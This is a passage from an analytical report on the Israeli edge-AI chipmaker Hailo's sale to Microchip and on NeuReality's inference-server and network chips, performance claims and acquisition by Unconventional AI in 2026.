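HP used Hailo's chips in accelerator cards for shop tills, and by June 2026 Hailo had sold more than 500,000 chips. But investors had put in about $680 for every chip sold, far more than a chip for cameras or small computers can earn. Hailo claimed more than 300 customers in its earlier announcements, while Microchip counted "more than 100 current customers" in July 2026. Globes' *Microchip buys Israeli edge AI chipmaker Hailo* (2026) reports only dozens, and that Hailo struggled to produce significant revenue. The counts probably use different definitions of a customer, but none of them suggests a fast-growing business.

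Unnamed people in the industry told Globes that Hailo's technology was excellent and the company was ahead of its time, because makers of cameras, robots and machines adopted edge AI more slowly than investors had expected. Any of them who had worked at Hailo or invested in it would have a reason to blame the timing. But Hailo also gave slow adoption as its reason for dropping some markets.

Waiting for the market was expensive because each new generation of chips takes years to design and test and costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Hailo also paid outside factories to make its chips, and demand for AI processors had pushed up prices in Taiwan. Cutting staff to get through a period of slow sales is harder for a chip company than for a software company, because its existing product soon becomes outdated.

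NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, bought Hailo's competitor Kinara roughly 18 months before Microchip bought Hailo. Izzition's *NXP Acquires AI Chip Startup Kinara* gives the price as $307 million in cash, for a company that had raised only $54 million. Kinara sold into the same slow market, but its investors had put in less than a sixth as much as Hailo's and got several times more for the company. Hailo also sold from a weak position, after its other options had failed. Some investors were still funding AI chips. Peddie notes that Axelera, another edge AI chipmaker, announced a funding round of more than $100 million in the week that Microchip completed its purchase. The slow market therefore explains only part of Hailo's fall, and its spending and the high valuations at which it raised the money probably mattered more.

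Competition is harder to assess. Large chipmakers now build AI accelerators into the ordinary processors that cameras and appliances already need. A device maker that uses one of these processors avoids buying a second chip and learning new software. ABI Research's *Incumbents and Challengers Form a Diverse and Dynamic Ecosystem* judged that the first of these built-in accelerators, in small control chips, had not been a great success, but that newcomers would struggle to persuade device makers to switch to new hardware. A built-in accelerator that is fast enough for the job can therefore win an order even when a separate chip is faster.

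The evidence on China is weaker. Globes reports that most of Hailo's customers were in East Asia, especially China. That left the company exposed to Chinese competitors and to political trouble between Israel's allies and China's, but the article doesn't link either to lost orders. American limits on AI chips are an unlikely cause because they apply to data-centre chips many times faster than Hailo's.

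### Inside Microchip

Microchip makes control chips for factories, cars, aircraft and other machines. Danon said in the announcement that Microchip's "customer reach, channel scale and broad technology portfolio" would bring Hailo's chips to more devices. This is plausible because a sales force that already sells control chips to a factory can also offer it an AI accelerator at little extra cost. Microchip also described Hailo's 10,000 developers as a steady source of future customers. Peddie reports that 80 percent of these developers work with Raspberry Pi computers, so many are probably hobbyists who will never place a large order.

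Peddie doubts that Hailo's and Microchip's technologies fit together well. Microchip has bought about a dozen companies in 20 years and usually grows by selling more kinds of parts to the same customers, without combining them closely. He sees no obvious link between Hailo and Microchip's existing AI software for programmable chips. The best match is with Neuronix, which Microchip bought in 2024, because its technology shrinks neural networks and smaller networks help on any chip. Peddie expects Microchip to keep selling Hailo's chips as separate products. That would suit industrial customers, who may need the same part for 10 to 20 years, but it is unclear whether Microchip will pay for new generations. The July announcement covers Hailo-8, Hailo-10 and Hailo-15 but no successor.

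In November 2026 Hailo's *Edge AI Goes Mass Market* (2026) appeared on a website that carried both companies' names and still offered all three families. In July, industry sources told Globes that they expected Danon to stay as head of Hailo and most of its remaining 110 employees to move to Microchip, which planned a second development centre in Israel for them. The announcement quotes Danon as Hailo's chief executive but names no position for him at Microchip.

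Danon has also called for more public spending on technology. At a panel in September 2025, he and three other technology executives argued that drones, data and defence needed urgent national investment, according to CTech's *What's at stake is not just building a company*. Their demand went beyond public computing power, and CTech's summary mentions no position on export rules. A national supercomputer would help Hailo only indirectly, by giving developers somewhere to train the networks that its chips run.

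## NeuReality under Moshe Tanach, 2019–2026

Moshe Tanach, Tzvika Shmueli and Yossi Kasus founded NeuReality in 2019 and based it in Caesarea, with Tanach as chief executive. Between them, they had worked at Intel, Marvell, Mellanox and Habana Labs, an Israeli maker of AI accelerators. According to Nenni's *CEO Interview with Moshe Tanach of NeuReality* (2026), Tanach had taken wireless and networking chips from design to mass production at Marvell and Intel. He had also led research and development at DesignArt Networks, which Qualcomm later bought. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality* (2026) calls DesignArt his own startup.

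Tanach thought AI inference cost too much mainly because of the system around the accelerator. Customers were putting ever faster GPUs in servers whose other parts could not keep them busy.

### One request, two servers

Suppose a street camera sends a compressed picture to a data centre, where a model checks it for a fallen cyclist. An ordinary server handles the request like this:

1. The network card receives the packets and writes them into the host's memory.
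2. The host CPU decrypts them, joins them into a complete request and passes it to the program that serves the model.
3. The host CPU decompresses the picture, shrinks it to the size the model expects and converts it to the accelerator's number format.
4. The serving program groups the picture with others that are waiting, copies the group to the accelerator and tells it to start.
5. The accelerator runs the model.
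6. The host CPU turns the result into a reply and hands it to the network card.

The accelerator, usually the most expensive part, does only step 5.

NeuReality's first chip, NR1, replaces both the network card and the host CPU. AIwire's *NeuReality Launches Accelerator-Agnostic NR1 Chip for AI Inference at Scale* (2025), a company announcement, lists its parts: two Ethernet ports of up to 100 gigabits per second, four decoders for video and JPEG pictures, 16 processors for sound and 16 for general calculation. NR1 also has Arm CPU cores, which run Linux. The chip's network engine receives and decrypts an incoming picture. A hardware scheduler, the "AI-Hypervisor", then passes the picture to a decoder, to a processor that shrinks it, and to an accelerator. The chip also sends the reply. Because hardware manages each handover, NR1 avoids most of the operating-system work and copying that an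 ordinary server does.

Joshi, in *Neureality Builds DPU for AI*, describes this as one step beyond a DPU, which leaves the host CPU in place.

### When the host holds the accelerator back

If the host can prepare *h* requests per second and the accelerator can serve *a*, the accelerator is busy for this share of the time:

$$\text{utilisation} = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{a}\right)$$

If a host prepares 1,000 requests per second and its accelerator can serve 2,500, the accelerator is 40 percent utilised. With an accelerator twice as fast, the server would still answer 1,000 requests per second, and utilisation would drop to 20 percent. A chip that prepared 2,500 requests per second would let the original server answer 2.5 times as many, which is the most its accelerator can serve.

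The gap can be wider in practice. *Jointly Optimizing Preprocessing and Inference for DNN-based Visual Analytics* (2020) tested ResNet-50 on an Nvidia T4 GPU in a rented server with four virtual CPU cores. Preparing the pictures was 7.1 times slower than running the model, so the GPU could have been busy at most 14 percent of the time. The test favors Tanach's argument because the model was small and the server had few CPU cores. Engineers can also prepare the pictures on the GPU, but *Beyond Inference* (2024) found that for medium-sized images this took about as much work as running the model, so a GPU doing both would process roughly half as many pictures.

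NR1 is much less useful for a language model that writes long answers. Suppose the accelerator generates 5,000 tokens per second across all its users, and the average answer is 500 tokens long. It finishes 10 answers per second, while the same host can prepare 1,000 questions per second. The accelerator is always busy, so faster preparation wouldn't help. At these speeds, preparation becomes the bottleneck only when answers average fewer than five tokens, for example when the model just labels messages as spam.

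This leaves out the host CPU's other job, which is scheduling. After every token, the CPU normally removes finished answers from the group, admits new ones and starts the accelerator on the next token. If the accelerator has to wait each time, the delay recurs hundreds of times in a long answer. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello et al., 2026) moved this scheduling onto the GPU. With the same model, GPU and scheduling rules, jobs took 1.16 to 1.70 times as long when scheduling stayed on the host CPU, and the slowdown was greatest for short answers. The complete Blink system, which also moves request handling to a network card, generated up to 2.1 times as many tokens per second as three widely used serving programs.

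These results support Tanach's view of the host CPU, but they point to a competitor for NR1. The network card was Nvidia's BlueField-3, so customers who already own one could get similar gains from software. Siavashi and colleagues put the scheduling on the GPU because they judged that the card's few processor cores couldn't make decisions fast enough for every token. NR1's hardware scheduler might avoid that problem, but NeuReality's announcements include no measurements to show whether it does.

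Adding more CPU cores is an even simpler remedy. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, tested servers with four and eight GPUs under heavy load. Going from barely enough cores to plenty made the first token of an answer arrive 1.47 to 7.11 times faster. They estimate that 16 more virtual cores add about 1.5 percent to the price of renting a server with eight H100s. Some of the GPUs that NeuReality wanted to keep busy may have been idle only because customers had rented too few cores.

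Extra cores did not remove every delay, and AI agents give the host more to do. An agent resends the whole conversation at each step. The GPU can reuse most of its earlier results, but the host has to split the entire text into tokens again. Chung and colleagues found that with long conversations and many simultaneous requests, this splitting accounted for up to about 80 percent of the wait for the first token. The splitting matters less when the answer is long.

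### The claim of 6.5 times

In May 2025 NeuReality announced that its trials had shown up to 6.5 times more token output than servers with x86 processors, the kind Intel and AMD make, "for the same cost and power envelope". The figure compares output per dollar and per watt, not the speed of a single accelerator. AIwire's June version adds that both systems ran the same model on the same accelerator. Neither announcement says which model produced the figure, how long the answers were or what the servers cost. The May announcement names Llama 3.3-70B in a separate comparison, but claims only a "lower" cost per million tokens, without giving a number.

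Better use of the accelerators cannot account for the whole 6.5-fold gain. NeuReality put average GPU utilisation in ordinary servers at 30 to 40 percent, and even going from 30 to 100 percent would give only 3.3 times the output. The remaining factor of about two would have to come from fitting more accelerators into the same budget and power supply. How many more would fit depends heavily on the x86 server NeuReality chose for the comparison and its price.

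No one appears to have tested the claim independently. The closest is a test of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at Cirrascale, an American cloud company. CORDIS's *AI-centric Server on Chip for increasing complexity and scale of AI inference*, a report on an EU-funded project, gives the result as "more than sixty percent higher performance" than a server built around a host CPU. Cirrascale and Qualcomm confirmed the result, but Cirrascale was trying out NeuReality's system and Qualcomm supplied accelerators for it. The result doesn't strictly contradict the 6.5 figure, which also includes cost and power. Still, 60 percent is close to what Siavashi and colleagues gained by moving token scheduling off the host, and it is probably the better guide to what NR1 does for a large language model.

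NR1's image results are more impressive. The same report gives 22,000 images per second for ResNet-50 on one NR1 card and 220,000 on ten. Perfect scaling is easier here because cards working on separate images have almost no data to exchange. NeuReality's earlier comparisons are harder to interpret. In June 2024, it compared NR1 paired with Qualcomm accelerators against servers that used Nvidia GPUs, so the gains could have come from either the NR1 or the different accelerators.

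### From a server chip to a network chip, then to software

By mid-2025 NeuReality had trials under way at Cirrascale, the investment company Fidelity, and Rebellions, a South Korean maker of AI accelerators. It was also planning a successor to NR1. That August, AIwire's *NeuReality Advances AI Head Node Architecture with Next-Gen NR2 Chip* (2025) repeated the original argument that faster GPUs are wasted if the "head node", the part of a server that feeds and manages them, can't keep up.

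A month later NeuReality announced that a network chip would come first. NR2 would consist of two pieces of silicon, one with up to 128 Arm CPU cores and one for networking, and the company would sell the networking piece separately as the NR2 AI-SuperNIC. Tanach said NR1 had dealt with the head node, but the network between GPUs was now a growing cause of idle time in training and inference. The change moved NeuReality into networking, the main business of Nvidia's Israeli engineers.

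The planned card would transfer 1.6 terabits, or 200 GB, per second. At that speed, the all-reduce of 140 GB of gradients would take 1.4 seconds, against 2.8 seconds on a card half as fast. The card would also do some of the adding itself. Tanach told Nenni that its latency would be under 500 nanoseconds, less than half that of cards from Nvidia and Broadcom. Lower latency hardly matters for large transfers, since saving half a microsecond on each of the 1,998 transfers in a thousand-chip ring saves about one millisecond in total. It matters more for small messages, such as those between GPUs that run a model together to answer a question. These were all design figures for a chip still in development, and Nvidia announced its own next card, ConnectX-9, the same month as the interview.

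NeuReality planned to supply selected customers in the second half of 2026 and begin mass production in 2027. In March 2026 it announced a third product, NR-NEXUS, software that runs inference for many models on any maker's CPUs, GPUs and network cards. Customers were already testing it, and the company promised a full release later that year.

It gave two reasons for the product. Demand for inference fluctuates constantly, which leaves GPUs idle between peaks, and operators often run separate software for each kind of hardware. An operator might run one model on its own Nvidia GPUs, which are overloaded at midday, and another on rented accelerators that are half idle. Software that manages both could move some of the work from the GPUs to the accelerators. Tanach also said operators needed "flexibility rather than lock-in".

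The Next Web's *NeuReality taps former Google AI director to steer its inference operating system* described a shift in ambition for a company that began by designing chips. The shift made NeuReality easier to buy from, because customers could try its NR-NEXUS software without replacing a server. But they could also use the software without buying an NR1 chip, and Nvidia already owned Run:ai, whose software allocates GPUs among jobs. Reports of NeuReality's sale in October mention neither a delivery of NR2 nor a full release of NR-NEXUS.

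### What Tanach has said about cost, energy and supply

Tanach's public statements about AI computing are mostly arguments for buying his products. He said in the May 2025 announcement that the challenge was making AI "economical enough for companies to deploy AI inferencing at scale". He told Nenni that energy efficiency would become a central factor in buying decisions, and that NR2 would use 2.5 watts per 100 gigabits per second. That is 40 watts per card at full speed.

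In April 2026 the company made its largest environmental claim, advertising research showing that more efficient networks could save 200 tons of carbon dioxide per rack each year. If a kilowatt-hour of electricity causes about 400 grams of emissions, this means a constant saving of 57 kilowatts, roughly half of what a large AI rack uses. A network card uses far less power than that, so the estimate presumably includes the energy that GPUs waste while they wait for data.

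When the sale was announced, Tanach said demand was growing against "finite energy and semiconductor capacity". NeuReality also presented cheaper inference as a way for governments and small businesses to afford AI. These statements include no policy proposals, such as export rules, subsidies or a national computing programme. His preference for open standards comes closest, but he recommended them to customers and did not ask governments to require them. NeuReality did benefit from public policy. The European Innovation Council, an EU funding body, supported the NR1 project, and CORDIS lists wider access to AI computing among the project's aims.

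### Money and the sale

NeuReality raised an $8 million seed round in 2021. The record of its later rounds is unclear. Joshi reports $35 million in 2021, led by Samsung Ventures. Globes, citing PitchBook data, reports $37 million in July 2023, led by Cardumen, XT and Varana, at a valuation of $220 million. These may be the same round, since the amounts are close. Globes puts the company's total funding at $105 million, which it considers modest for an AI chip company.

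On 26 October 2026 Unconventional AI, a startup in Mountain View, California, announced that it was buying NeuReality for cash and shares. Neither company disclosed the price. Globes reports market estimates of $150 million to $200 million, or 1.4 to 1.9 times the money NeuReality had raised. The earliest investors, who invested at a valuation of $12 million, should do very well even after later rounds diluted their stakes. Those who paid the 2023 price may lose money, unless their shares entitle them to be repaid first. Investors' returns also depend on what Unconventional's shares turn out to be worth.

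Unconventional had raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025) names Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investors. The company wants to make AI computing 1,000 times more energy-efficient. An ordinary chip represents numbers as ones and zeros and uses energy at every programmed step. Unconventional is working on analogue circuits, in which physical quantities such as voltages can represent numbers directly. Many simple elements in these circuits influence one another until they reach a state that gives the answer. Andreessen Horowitz's *Investing in Unconventional* lists oscillators among the possible elements and calls the project "an incredibly ambitious bet", because analogue computers have been hard to scale up. EconoTimes notes that the company has not reported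 reaching its efficiency target, although Globes writes as if the chip had already met it.

Even if the chip works, the power used by the rest of the server could cancel out most of the gain. Suppose accelerators use 80 of every 100 watts in a server, and host CPUs, memory and networking use the other 20. If the accelerators become 1,000 times more efficient, the server still needs just over 20 watts, so it is only about five times more efficient. This is Tanach's old argument applied to energy, and it makes NeuReality a sensible purchase. Unconventional's chief executive, Naveen Rao, called the goal "a systems problem as much as a physics problem".

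Rao gave a more immediate reason to Nellis (2026), in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. AI tools had sped up Unconventional's research, its second test chip was nearly complete, and it needed engineers who had turned designs into finished products. He knew NeuReality's engineers well because he had invested early in the company and served on its board. This gave him a conflict of interest, since he would gain from a high price as a NeuReality shareholder but want a low one as head of the buyer. Both boards approved the agreement, but the reports don't describe how they handled the conflict.

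The sale still appears to be pending, since I found no report of its completion by early December. Tanach is expected to move to Unconventional with the founding team, though neither company has described his role. About 40 people will join Unconventional, which intends to keep an engineering centre in Israel. Globes reports that some sales, marketing and finance staff will lose their jobs. NeuReality said in March that it employed 80 people in Israel, Poland and the United States, so either the cuts are large or the company had already shrunk.

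Gilad (2026), in *בכ-200 מיליון דולר*, saw the deal as an example of how hard it is for Israeli chip companies to grow independently. Xsight Labs, an Israeli maker of networking chips, is evidence against a general rule. It raised more than $300 million at a valuation of $2.8 billion in July 2026, the month in which Hailo agreed to its sale. Investors were still willing to back an independent Israeli chip company, and in the field NR2 was meant to enter. Raising money is only part of growing, and Hailo was sold two years after being valued at $1.2 billion. But Xsight raised nearly three times as much in that one round as the $105 million NeuReality raised in seven years. NeuReality had to use that money to pay for a finished server chip, a network chip and an operating system for inference, so a shortage of money for its plans explains the sale better than its nationality does.
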